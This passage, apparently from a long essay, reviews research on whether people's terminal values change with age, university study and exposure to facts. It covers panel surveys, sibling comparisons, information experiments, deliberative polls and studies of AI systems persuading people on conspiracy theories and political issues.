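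The New Zealand study also shows why comparing old and young people at a single time is a risky way to judge how values change with age. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, individual New Zealanders became less conservative over the three years, even though older people valued conservation more than younger people did. The age difference may exist because the older people grew up in more conservative times.

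### Real change or noise?

A person whose values haven't changed may still give different answers on different days, perhaps because she is tired or reads "social order" in a new way. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite an average correlation of 0.75 between ratings six weeks apart. Few people can have changed what they want from life in that time, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is presumably noise.

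A Dutch panel can be used to estimate how much of the change over longer periods is also noise. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* reports correlations between seven surveys from 2008 to 2020. The average correlation was 0.53 both between the first two surveys, a year apart, and between the last two, three years apart. Over the full 12 years, it was only slightly lower, at 0.44. If real change were the main reason people's answers differed, the correlation should have been clearly lower over three years than over one.

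We can use these figures for a rough calculation. Let r be the correlation we would see if people's real priorities never changed, so that only noise lowered it. Let s be the correlation between people's real priorities at one survey and the next. There are six gaps between seven surveys, so if noise and real change are about the same each time,

r × s = 0.53 and r × s⁶ = 0.44

Dividing the second equation by the first gives s⁵ = 0.83, so s is about 0.96 and r about 0.55. The correlation between people's real priorities in 2008 and 2020 is s⁶, or about 0.80. So people's positions relative to one another did shift over 12 years, but much less than you would think from the raw correlation of 0.44. The estimate may be a little high, because it comes from people who answered every survey, who may lead unusually settled lives.

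Measurement noise makes values look less stable than they are, but a wish to seem consistent could make them look more stable. One way to check for the second effect is to have other people rate a person's values. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* compared people's ratings of their own values with ratings by people who knew them, and the ratings by others were no less stable over three years. Those ratings could also overstate stability, though, because people can be slow to revise their opinion of a friend.

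### Settled dispositions or continual updating?

Sociologists have a similar dispute about attitudes. Some think people form their outlook early, and later experiences move them only for a while. Others think people keep revising their views, and each revision becomes the starting point for the next. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to test these views against each other with only three surveys.

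Suppose a survey asks a woman whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home. On a scale from 1 to 4, she answers 2 in 2008 and 4 in 2010. If she has really changed her mind, our best guess for 2012 is 4. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, our best guess is the average of the two, 3. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predict the third answer with the formula

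third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of those two. φ should be 0.5 if everyone has settled views, and closer to 1 if people update their views.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed Americans three times over four years. On the whole, the results fitted settled dispositions better. Most of the changes in people's answers seemed to be temporary or just noise. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. They were also somewhat more common in public behaviour, such as going to church or belonging to a party, than in private attitudes.

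The test has some limitations. Noise pushes φ towards 0.5, so it can hide real updating. If the whole population moved in the same direction, α would absorb the shift and the test would miss it. A φ above 0.5 doesn't show how many people changed, since a few people making large, lasting changes could produce it.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objects that findings like these come from short panels and conflict with growing evidence from longer panels that people change after major life transitions. Lersch proposes a model in which early experience has lasting effects but people can still change later. The Dutch figures suggest how both sides could be partly right. A correlation of 0.96 between one survey and the next would be very hard to distinguish from no change in a four-year study, but the small changes add up over decades.

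### Whose values change most?

Henry Richardson thought that people revise their ends to make them fit together. If so, people whose values fit together badly should change them more. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea on 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from six countries.

The researchers measured how far each child's ratings departed from the pattern of Schwartz's circle. A child who cared a lot about achievement and very little about power, its neighbour on the circle, would fit less well than one who rated them about the same. Children who fitted badly at the start did change more. The average correlations between poor fit and later change ranged from 0.29 to 0.40 when the researchers compared children with the pattern found in the sample, and from 0.15 to 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle.

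Richardson's account would predict this, but noise could produce the same result. A bored nine-year-old who picks answers at random will appear to have an odd set of values in the first survey and a different odd set in the second. Daniel and colleagues say that their results don't show what causes the change. It would help to know whether the children who changed most ended up with values that fitted together better, as Richardson would expect.

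People also seem to hold more firmly to the values they care about most. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, asked 2,875 Australian adults to choose the most and least important values from short lists, and asked them again two years later. They estimated the correlation between the two sets of answers separately for different levels of importance. For concern about animals, it was 0.48 near the 20th percentile, among people who cared relatively little, and 0.95 near the 80th. For wealth, it rose from 0.25 to 0.92. Most of the 20 values followed this pattern, but personality traits did not.

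The main exceptions were security, and kindness and dependability towards people close to us. Lake and colleagues suggest that almost everyone is under pressure to act on these values, whether or not they care much about them. They think people usually strengthen a value by acting on it, and act most on the values they care about most.

People can rate something highly even if they want it only as a means, so this finding doesn't necessarily show that terminal values are more stable than instrumental ones.

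### Major life events

Major life events, such as becoming a parent, emigrating or living through a war, might change people's values more than ordinary years do. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies and found an average change of about a third of a standard deviation (SD). The results varied so much between studies that this average means little by itself. The largest effect, 0.94 SD, was on conservation values after war or terrorism, but it came from only three samples.

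Pop and David counted the passing of time as one of their "events". Time alone was associated with changes of 0.28 to 0.46 SD in the four broad values, while emigration was associated with changes of only about 0.2 SD in the three for which they had results. Much of the change after an event might therefore have happened anyway. They were also looking for change in either direction and seem to have counted rises and falls alike, in which case chance fluctuations in small samples would have added to the average instead of cancelling out.

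Other researchers have found little change even in dramatic circumstances. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 between two surveys, with averages shifting by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, found that people mostly kept their rank relative to one another, even through potentially life-changing transitions.

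### Did learning change anyone's ends?

The people in these panels learned a great deal over the years. If what they learned had often changed their terminal values, and in different directions, we would expect the correlations over 12 years to be lower than they were in the Dutch panel. This is some support for the empirical version of the stability claim, at least if the claim is only that information changes *mainly* instrumental values.

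The changes that did occur are harder to interpret. A woman who cares more about security at 45 than she did at 25 may have learned how easily people lose their jobs. But the change may also come from having children, being burgled or simply getting older, and a panel study can't separate these causes.

Broad ratings can also stay the same while a person's ends change. Kate could come to love surgery for its own sake and still rate achievement at 5. A man might help his neighbours at 30 so that they will like him, and at 50 because he cares about them. If he rated helpfulness at 6 both times, it would have changed from a means to an end without affecting his score.

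The stability claim also says that information changes instrumental values more than terminal ones. Kiley and Vaisey's results don't fit this well, because they found few lasting changes even though many of their questions were about public policy, which people often support as a means to something else. If people rarely change their minds about means either, stable terminal values may show only that people are slow to change in general.

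In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) followed 79 middle-aged, mostly well-educated adults for nine years. They expected "terminal" values such as security and self-respect to be more stable than the value people placed on leisure, which they classed as instrumental. They found no clear difference, and neither kind changed systematically with life events.

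The sample is small, and leisure is a poor example of a means because many people who look forward to a free afternoon want it for its own sake. A better test would ask the same people every year how much they care about the incomes of the poor and whether they favour a higher minimum wage, and see which answer changed more as they learned about the effects of a higher minimum wage.

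## Does university change what students want or only what they believe?

Students spend years learning new things at an age when people's values are less settled than they will be later, so university is a good place to check whether information often changes terminal values. In Britain and the United States, graduates tend to be more liberal than other people about issues such as race, crime and gender roles.

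This difference could be a selection effect, if teenagers with liberal views are more likely to go to university. Students' views might also change while they are there, or afterwards because of the jobs they get. And if studying changes someone's views, it may change only her beliefs about what leads to what.

### Siblings with and without degrees

A sister and brother grow up in the same house with the same parents, but only the sister goes to university. If she supports equality between men and women more strongly than he does, their upbringing probably isn't the reason.

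*Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) made this comparison using British household surveys from 1994 to 2020. It scored attitudes from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more liberal or left-wing answers. The table shows how far graduates scored above or below people without degrees.

| Attitudes to | Everyone | After adjusting for background, job and earlier attitudes | Between siblings |
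|---|---|---|---|
| Gender roles | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| The environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| The economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Comparing siblings cut the apparent effect of university on gender attitudes by 71 percent, even after the usual adjustments, and reversed the apparent effect on environmental attitudes. Simon concluded that graduates' attitudes differ mostly because people whose upbringing encourages those attitudes are also more likely to go to university.

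The evidence for this is weaker than the 71 percent suggests, because few families in the surveys could be used to compare siblings. The sibling result for gender roles comes from 1,278 people, and the environment result from only 268. With samples this small, the true effect on gender attitudes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.18, so it might be zero or as large as the estimate that didn't compare siblings. Simon argues that the sibling results for gender and the environment would have been statistically significant in a larger sample, but this assumes a larger sample would have produced the same estimates.

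A sibling comparison can also miss real effects. If a sister who went to university brings her brother round to her new views, university has changed them both, but comparing them will show no difference.

Changed factual beliefs could explain the remaining effect on gender attitudes. Someone may think mothers should stay at home because children suffer when their mothers work. If she then reads that those children do just as well, she may change her mind while still caring just as much about children's welfare.

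### The same people before and after

*Does university make you more liberal?* (Scott, 2022) followed people born in Britain during one week of April 1970 and compared each person's answers at 16, 26, 30 and 42. A person's childhood is the same before and after she gets a degree, so it can't easily explain why her answers changed. Scott also allowed for how people without degrees changed over the same years.

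Getting a degree reduced authoritarianism, meaning support for social order over individual liberty, by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD) and racial prejudice by about 0.15 SD. It also made people more right-wing about the economy. This shift was a little over 0.15 SD among the 1,520 people who answered every question, and about 0.35 SD when Scott filled in missing answers with statistical estimates.

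Scott and Simon disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Scott measured the total effect of a degree, including the effects of anything it led to, such as a better job or a move to a city. Simon adjusted for people's jobs and so left out any effect that came through them. They also measured different attitudes. Most of Scott's graduates would have finished in the early 1990s, before much of the expansion of British universities, while Simon's finished between 1994 and 2020. Simon's margins of error are also wide enough that both could be right.

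The shift to the right on economics is the easiest of Scott's results to explain without a change in ends. Graduates usually earn more, so higher taxes cost them more. A woman who has always wanted a comfortable life has a new reason to vote against a tax rise once she has a large salary.

The fall in authoritarianism is harder to interpret. Scott's scale included statements about the death penalty and stiffer sentences, which people can come to reject either because they stop believing in deterrence or because they stop wanting criminals to suffer. One of the statements about prejudice concerned whether people would mind if half the children at their child's school were of another race. A father who minded because he expected worse teaching could change his mind after seeing the exam results. If he minded because he disliked being around people of other races, and then stopped disliking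 it, he would have changed what he wanted for its own sake.

A more recent study, *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?* (Simon, Devine and Furlong, 2025), found the opposite effect on economic views, using a panel survey of people in England and Wales between 2014 and 2024. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores are more right-wing, people who got degrees during those years moved from 3.22 to 3.00, while people without degrees moved from 3.06 to 3.13. The new graduates may not yet have been earning the salaries that could push them to the right. They were also unusual students, graduating at an average age of 39.

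On social attitudes, the same study suggests that selection into university matters far more than studying there. Future graduates were already 1.58 points less authoritarian than other people before they graduated, and 1.62 points less afterwards. However, the "before" scores include answers given during university, so they may already reflect some of university's effect.

Simon and colleagues expected the humanities and social sciences to make students more liberal than other subjects do. Instead, students of other subjects became slightly more liberal than humanities and social science students did. The other subjects included economics, law and business as well as the sciences, so the result is weak evidence about any one subject.

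### Calling oneself a liberal

Many studies ask people only whether they are liberal or conservative, and people can change their answer without changing their minds about anything else. *Clarifying the Diploma Divide*, by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, used data on 483,885 Americans to separate what people think about political issues from what they call themselves. For at least half a century, graduates have held more left-wing views than other people on social issues, though not on economic ones. But until the 2010s they were no more likely to call themselves liberal.

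*The diploma divide is real* (Dolan, 2026) uses data in which about three-quarters of the people were students who had described their politics at the beginning and end of their degrees. About 58 percent of these students chose the same label both times. Those who graduated in the mid-1990s hardly moved on average, while later students moved somewhat to the left. The researchers had no comparison group of young people who weren't at university, so some of these students might have moved left anyway. The public seems to expect much more change, since the 494 adults the researchers asked to guess the shift put it at about twice its real size.

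If a student starts calling herself liberal, that is poor evidence that her terminal values have changed. She may have learned what the word means, or decided that the conservative politicians on television are nothing like her. In either case, a change in her beliefs would be enough to explain the new label.

*The Value Clarification Hypothesis* reports that the link between education and liberal moral attitudes varies greatly with people's politics and is strong among Americans who call themselves liberal. We would expect this if education helped people work out which positions fit an outlook they already had. The student who settled on physiotherapy did something similar with her idea of a good career. But the same pattern could also arise if education changed people's moral attitudes and they then started calling themselves liberal.

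### Two students, two subjects

All students grow older and meet new people at university, but what they learn depends on their subject. Comparing students across subjects therefore helps separate the effect of what they learn from the effects of age and new acquaintances. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) made this comparison in *Changing Minds*, using surveys that about 300,000 students at 477 American colleges completed when they arrived and again when they graduated.

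Suppose two students start at the same college in the same year. Both call themselves middle-of-the-road, want a national health care plan, say money is fairly important to them, and intend to study biology. One does, but the other switches to economics. If their politics differ four years later, the subject they studied may well be the reason. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer used a statistical version of this comparison, adjusting for students' political views, life goals and intended subjects at the start.

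They used natural science students as the baseline:

- Students of the social sciences and humanities ended up about 0.09 SD further left.
- Students of economics and business ended up about 0.14 SD further right.
- Students of engineering, health and education ended up about 0.06 SD further right.

For comparison, new students from New York and Texas differed by 0.32 SD. "Further right" here means relative to students in other fields. The share of economics and business students who called themselves liberal or far left still rose by about 2 percentage points during college, compared with about 8 points in the natural sciences and more than 10 in the social sciences and humanities.

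The student who switched to economics may already have been changing. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer calculated how strong a hidden difference like this would have to be to explain the result. A difference that predicted students' final politics as well as their starting politics did would need to be about 165 times as closely connected with their choice of subject as their starting politics was. After the other adjustments, starting politics accounts for only 0.04 percent of the remaining variation in choice of subject, and 165 times that is less than 7 percent. A growing interest in making money could conceivably account for that much, so it is reassuring that the estimates barely changed when the researchers also adjusted for students' career plans.

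Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer also looked at colleges that had suddenly expanded their business and economics programmes, in some cases after a large donation. The share of students graduating in these subjects rose by about 4 percentage points, and the average graduate moved 0.05 SD to the right. This supports the main result, because the timing of a donation doesn't depend on the politics of future students. But the effect seems too big. If only the extra economics and business students had changed, each would have had to move by 1.25 SD, over five times the gap that the main analysis found between their subjects and the humanities and social sciences. The researchers point out that other students at these colleges may have taken more business courses too. The margin of error is also wide, and the true shift could be as small as 0.01 SD, which would remove the conflict with the main analysis.

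### Which opinions changed?

Economics and business students moved right mainly on economic policy. Their agreement that wealthy people should pay a larger share of taxes fell from 52 percent when they arrived to 48 percent when they left. Among social science students, agreement rose from 62 to 67 percent. Support for a national health care plan fell from 63 to 57 percent in economics and business and rose from 73 to 75 percent in the social sciences.

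Factual beliefs alone could explain this. An economics student may learn a model in which high taxes discourage investment and conclude that taxing the rich would leave poor people with fewer jobs. A sociology student may read about how wealth passes from parents to children and conclude that such a tax would do more good than she had thought. Both might care about the poor just as much as they did at 18.

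The leftward shift in the social sciences and humanities came mainly from cultural issues, and some of the questions on those issues were about facts. Students were asked, for example, whether racial discrimination was no longer a major problem in America. The share of social science students who agreed fell from 15 to 10 percent, which is by definition a change of belief. Students were also asked whether laws against homosexual relationships were important. Support fell in every field, from 32 to 24 percent in economics and business and from 23 to 15 percent in the social sciences. One student might have supported such laws because she thought these relationships harmed people, and then learned that they don't. Another might have supported them because she found the relationships disgusting, and lost that feeling after getting to know a gay couple, without changing her mind about any consequence.

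### Is it the teaching?

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer estimate that the average politics of classmates could explain at most about 6 percent of the gap between economics and business on one side and the social sciences and humanities on the other. To test whether students pick up their politics from one another, they compared students who took the same programme in different years, because the new students are a little more left-wing in some years than in others. Students who started in the more left-wing years did not graduate further left than the rest.

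Expecting to be rich doesn't seem to explain why economics and business students become more right-wing. These subjects had about the same effect at colleges where their graduates earned a lot as at colleges where they earned less. The 2008 financial crisis also didn't noticeably change their effect on students' views about taxing the wealthy, even though it must have worried students who hoped to work in banking.

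That leaves teaching, which Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer consider the main cause. They found that when the teachers in one humanities department were 1 SD further left than those in another, their students ended up about 0.08 SD further left. In the social sciences the figure was 0.07 SD. In economics and business, the teachers' politics made no clear difference. If teaching moves those students, the cause may be the material itself, since students learn much the same supply and demand analysis whatever their lecturer's politics.

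Besides giving students information, a lecturer can show them what to admire, which questions to take seriously and what sort of person to become. She may do this without meaning to, unlike someone who teaches ethics to make students behave better. The researchers tested only one kind of influence from classmates. A finance student whose friends often talk about internships might come to care more about money even if those friends never mention politics.

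### What students said they wanted in life

In the same surveys, students rated the importance of various goals from 1 (not important) to 4 (essential). These ratings come closer to measuring ends. The table shows each field's estimated effect relative to the natural sciences, in standard deviations. The last row shows how much natural science students changed during college.

| Field | Being well off financially | Helping others in difficulty | Influencing social values | Raising a family | Developing a meaningful philosophy of life |
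|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business | +0.32 | −0.09 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Engineering and maths | +0.14 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Health and education | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.17 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Social sciences | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Humanities and arts | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.23 | −0.07 | +0.15 |
| *Change in natural sciences* | −0.28 | +0.11 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.22 |

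Studying economics and business raised the importance students placed on being well off by 0.32 SD and lowered the importance they placed on helping others by about 0.1 SD. The effect on being well off was more than twice as large as the field's effect on students' political labels.

The last row suggests that economics and business students left college with much the same goals they had brought with them, while natural science students became less interested in money and more interested in helping people. Natural science students' interest in money fell by 0.28 SD. Adding the effect of economics and business to that change gives a rise of only 0.04 SD for economics and business students. The same sum for helping others gives a rise of 0.02 SD. These sums are rough, because the effects are adjusted for differences between students and the last row isn't.

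For most people, being well off is largely a means, since they want money for a house, for their children or for a secure old age. A student might rate it higher after learning what houses cost. She might also do so after learning what bank jobs pay, because a goal can seem more worth having once it is within reach. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's tests of expected earnings don't rule this out, because they covered political views and not life goals. So changed factual beliefs could explain the rise of 0.32 SD. We could test this by asking students, as we imagined asking the retired plumber, whether they would still want to be rich if somebody guaranteed them everything they meant to buy.

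Helping others in difficulty is more likely to be something students value for its own sake. Few people would say they want to help a stranger only for their own benefit. But an economics student could rate it lower because her course convinced her that trade lifts more people out of poverty than charity does. She would still think people's suffering matters but would have changed her mind about how to help. Her rating wouldn't show which of the two had changed, because the phrase "helping others in difficulty" covers both.

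Studying engineering or maths lowered the importance students placed on helping others by 0.14 SD, more than studying economics or business did, though engineering courses teach little about self-interest or charity. This is evidence that what economists teach doesn't explain all of the change. Perhaps engineering students just missed out on something that made other students more concerned about people, such as reading about their lives.

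These surveys also come close to the test that the panel studies lacked, because they asked the same people about both their goals and policies. If information changes mainly instrumental values, views on policy should move more than goals like helping others. This happened in economics and business, where support for taxing the wealthy and for national health care each fell by 0.18 SD relative to the natural sciences, about twice as much as the importance of helping others. But in the social sciences, the importance of helping others rose by 0.10 SD, slightly more than support for the two policies, which rose by 0.05 and 0.07 SD. The evidence is therefore mixed, and the differences in the social sciences are too small to support either side.

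### Does economics make students selfish?

Girardi and colleagues (2024) tested how selfishly students behaved, rather than whether they said money matters. They compared students before and after a term of economics with students who weren't taking it, and found that the course had no discernible effect on selfish behaviour in experiments. The economics students didn't come to expect more selfishness from other people either.

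This fits the idea that economics and business students mostly keep the goals they arrived with. It doesn't conflict with the 0.32 SD figure, because a term is much shorter than a degree and someone can want a high salary and still share money fairly in an experiment. If economics students are more selfish than others, Girardi and colleagues' result suggests that many of them were already selfish before they began studying economics.

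### Surer about right and wrong

In *College and the “Culture War”*, Broćić and Miles (2021) used a survey that followed young Americans from their teens, starting in 2002, until they were between 23 and 29. People with degrees in the humanities, arts or social sciences were less likely than people who had never been to college to agree that there are no definite rights and wrongs for everybody. The difference was about 0.19 standard deviations, and about 0.24 for those who went on to graduate study. Science and engineering students also became surer that some things are definitely right or wrong. These findings are the opposite of what critics once claimed, which was that American universities taught students that morality is relative.

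The humanities, arts and social science graduates also agreed more strongly that people should adjust their moral views as the world changes. These two opinions are compatible, because a graduate may think both that slavery was always wrong and that people in 1800 should have changed their minds about it.

A student who cares about refugees may at first think that people who don't care about them have different tastes, and later decide that those people are making a mistake. Neither opinion is a terminal value, and she may care about refugees exactly as much as before. The rise in moral absolutism, which Broćić and Miles measured with a single question, is therefore no evidence that students' terminal values changed. Absolutism might lead to such a change later if it made students less willing to listen to people who disagreed with them.

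Their questions about moral concerns come closer to measuring terminal values. People with and without degrees did not differ in their concern for care and fairness, as the empirical version of the stability claim predicts. But graduates in the humanities, arts and social sciences scored about 0.34 standard deviations lower than people who had never been to college on concern for social order, which includes loyalty, respect for authority and purity.

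New factual beliefs might explain a loss of respect for authority. Someone who obeyed officials because she thought they usually knew best might stop after reading a history of the Vietnam War. A loss of loyalty is harder to explain this way, since many people are loyal to their families and countries without expecting anything to come of it. Of all the results about university, this may be the most promising sign of a change in terminal values, but it is also one of the least secure, because the survey asked about these concerns only once, at the end. Broćić and Miles adjusted for things like how religious people had been as teenagers, but they couldn't check whether future graduates already cared less about loyalty at 16.

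### Fifty years after Bennington

Most of these studies stop within a few years of graduation, and a student's new outlook might fade once she leaves. The best-known evidence that it can last comes from Bennington, a small women's college in Vermont. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that students there, most from well-off conservative families, became more liberal the longer they stayed. Researchers questioned many of the same women again in the early 1960s and in 1984, and most were still liberal.

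Newcomb put much of the change down to the community. The most admired students at Bennington tended to be liberal, and newcomers wanted to fit in. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that classmates' politics made almost no difference, but they measured small differences between one year's students and the next. They also note that other studies have found stronger effects among students who live together. At Bennington, a few hundred young women lived and ate together far from any city.

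New factual beliefs can explain some of the change in the women's politics. A banker's daughter who arrived during the Depression may not have known how many people were out of work, and she could have supported President Roosevelt's relief programmes as soon as she found out. But what she learned about unemployment in 1936 would hardly have helped her decide how to vote in 1984, so something more general than an opinion about relief must have lasted. She may have come to care about poor people for their own sake. However, many of the women also married men and chose friends who shared their politics, and a woman who stayed liberal mainly because everyone around her was liberal would have given the researchers the same answers.

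## What changes when people are given facts?

Students meet new people as well as new ideas, so it is hard to say how much of any change comes from what they learn. Researchers can better isolate the effect of facts by giving them to a random subset of participants and then asking everyone the same questions.

If the stability claim is true, giving people facts should change their beliefs, and their views on policies to the extent that those views depend on the beliefs, but not what they want for its own sake.

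How much new information should change someone's view of a policy depends on their other reasons for holding that view. Suppose a woman assigns a value of 10 to the extra income that a higher minimum wage would bring to poor families, and −30 to heavy job losses. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of heavy job losses, the policy is worth 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4 to her, and she supports it. If a study convinces her that the chance is 30 percent, the policy is worth 1, and she still supports it. At 50 percent it is worth −5, and she opposes it. The values she assigns to incomes and jobs are the same in all three cases. An experimenter who raised her estimate from 20 to 30 percent and asked only whether she supported the policy would wrongly conclude that the information had no effect.

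### Learning both sides' facts about guns

Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025), in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, tested how facts affect views on gun control among 1,011 Americans who supported one of the two main parties. They randomly assigned some participants to study a large set of facts about guns, some awkward for supporters of gun control and others for its opponents. The rest studied facts about a different topic. The researchers paid people in both groups a few dollars for remembering what they read, but not for expressing any particular opinion.

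People learned the facts that counted against their own side as well as those that supported it. On average, their views on gun policy became more moderate, and the effect was still visible a month later. This is what the stability claim predicts. A supporter of a ban who learns the facts her opponents rely on may decide that it would save fewer lives than she thought, while caring about those lives just as much. The result also fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that the two sides disagree partly about what would reduce crime.

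In the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the payment made people unusually keen to be accurate. Stagnaro and Amsalem agreed, but replied that they had paid both groups, so the payment alone could not explain the difference. Another reviewer pointed out that people seldom choose to read a balanced set of facts. That limits what we can infer from the experiment about ordinary life, but matters less for the stability claim, which is about what happens once people have learned something.

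A more serious limitation is that moderate views on guns are not ends, so someone could have become more moderate because she started to value other people's freedom for its own sake. But there is little sign of a deeper change. A reviewer noted that people's dislike of the other party did not seem to change, even though they had just learned some of the facts on its side.

In an older experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies that pointed in opposite directions, and both groups reported becoming surer of their original view. This seemed to show that facts drive people apart, but as *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* explains, the researchers had asked people how much their attitudes had changed and did not measure the attitudes themselves afterwards. Later researchers who measured them found no hardening, and if anything a slight move towards the middle.

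### When beliefs move and policy views don't

Economists have run many similar experiments about redistribution, the use of taxes and public spending to help people with low incomes. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 of these studies. The information corrected the mistaken belief it addressed in 31 of the 32 cases where researchers checked. But 63 percent of 185 results for people's views on redistribution showed no statistically significant effect.

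In one experiment described in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021), people raised their estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth of the population by 9.7 percentage points, but their views on policy hardly changed on average. In another, information about the income distribution made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had increased, again with little effect on their policy views.

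Information about redistribution probably has some effect. If it had no effect on anyone, about 5 percent of the results would be statistically significant by chance, but 37 percent were. Small experiments also miss many real effects.

Information seems to have more influence when it bears directly on a policy's effects. In an experiment described by Haaland and colleagues, people read research showing that low-skilled immigration had not harmed local workers. They became 0.17 SD more optimistic about its effects on the labour market and 0.14 SD more favourable to it, so their policy views moved almost as much as their beliefs. Similarly, Marino and colleagues report that people who had underestimated how much the government spends on schools tend to want less spending once they learn the true figure.

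By contrast, someone who learns that few poor children become rich has learned that there is a problem, but not whether a higher tax would solve it. Several studies in the review give this as the reason they found no effect.

Accurate information can widen disagreement without changing anyone's ends. Most people think they are closer to the middle of the income distribution than they are. When poor people in Argentina learned that they were poorer than they had thought, they became more supportive of redistribution. A rich person who learns that she is richer than she thought may come to oppose it, since she now expects to pay for it. Their views can move in opposite directions even if both want more money for their families. Across 403 comparisons between groups, such as rich and poor or left and right, Marino and colleagues found that information widened the gap in 49 cases, narrowed it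 in 41 and made no clear difference in the rest.

### Good news about trade

Facts can also have the opposite of the expected effect. For *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (2023), Alfaro, Chen and Chor surveyed about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022. As expected, people who read that imports from China had led to manufacturing job losses became keener to limit imports than people who read nothing. But so did people who read that trade with China had lowered prices, or that it had led to more service jobs and more jobs overall. The shift was between a sixth and a third of the existing gap between Republicans and independents.

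The reasons people gave suggest that they still wanted the same things. Those who wanted limits were mostly worried about imports competing with American workers, or about imports from countries like China. People who had read nothing gave the same reasons. So the good news may have reminded readers of their worries without easing them. For example, a woman who already wanted her neighbours to have jobs may read that imported washing machines are cheap and think of the local factory that used to make them.

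Inattention may partly explain the shift, which was smaller among people who spent longer reading. A 2026 version of the paper traces the effect particularly to people who paid little attention and to politically engaged Republicans.

### What a missing effect can mean

When someone accepts a fact and still supports a policy, she may want the policy for its own sake, or because it serves an end that the fact doesn't affect. But she may also have other factual reasons for supporting it. A German experiment shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

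In *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026) told some of their 3,066 participants about Marino and colleagues' finding that informing people about inequality usually doesn't change their views on redistribution. The share who thought such information mostly has no effect on support for redistribution rose from 46 to 63 percent. But people remained just as willing to have the government provide the information, and were no less likely to subscribe to a newsletter about inequality or donate to a research group that studies it.

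In the experiment, changing people's beliefs about whether information campaigns work left their support for the campaigns intact. This suggests that most of them didn't want campaigns as a means of changing minds. The correlation alone could have suggested that they did, since people who doubted that campaigns worked were less supportive of them from the start.

When asked separately why an informed public matters, about 40 percent of respondents mentioned democracy, such as people's ability to take part in politics and form their own opinions. Blesse and colleagues conclude that people support information campaigns mainly because of their views about democracy, not because they think the campaigns are effective. But someone who wants voters to be informed so that democracy works better still wants this as a means, though to a different result. We could ask her whether she would want the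 public to know about inequality even if it made no difference to how anyone voted or how well the country was run. If she said yes, it would be more plausible that she values public knowledge as an end.

Group loyalty is another possible explanation. In the trade experiment, Republicans reacted more strongly than Democrats, and the gap between the parties' supporters grew by about a third. Suppose a man opposes imports because his party does. Facts about prices would give him no reason to change his mind, but he might change it quickly if his party's leaders changed theirs. He would then be supporting import limits as a way to stand by his party, which he might value for its own sake or because all his friends belong to it. A researcher could test this by telling some people that their party had changed its position and others that imports had lowered prices, then comparing how much each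 group's views changed.

### A weekend of discussion

In most of these experiments, people read for a few minutes by themselves. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what people would think if they had more time and better information. The organisers invite a random sample of the public to spend a weekend together. Participants read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, and question experts and politicians. They answer the same poll questions before and after.

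About 300 people discussed crime at the first British deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994. Agreement that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 percent. This question separates a belief about whether prison works from support for the policy. Participants who changed their answer had changed their minds about a means of reducing crime, and may have wanted less crime as much as before.

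A question about ends would be whether criminals deserve prison even if it prevents no crime. If answers to that question changed too, it would still be unclear whether facts had changed them. Someone who spends a weekend talking with a burglary victim and a former prisoner learns facts, but she also gets to know them and may come to care about people she had never thought about.

### Conversations with AI systems

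Unlike a leaflet, an AI system can give each person the facts that bear on her own reasons. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. This shows that tailored facts can change beliefs that many people had thought immune to evidence. But whether a secret group planned an assassination is a factual question, so the result tests only the first step of the stability claim's prediction.

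*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the next step, from beliefs to policy views. In three experiments, AI systems tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes.

When the researchers told the AI systems only to be as persuasive as possible, people's agreement moved by 8.3 points compared with a control group. When they told the systems to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved by 10.6 points. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

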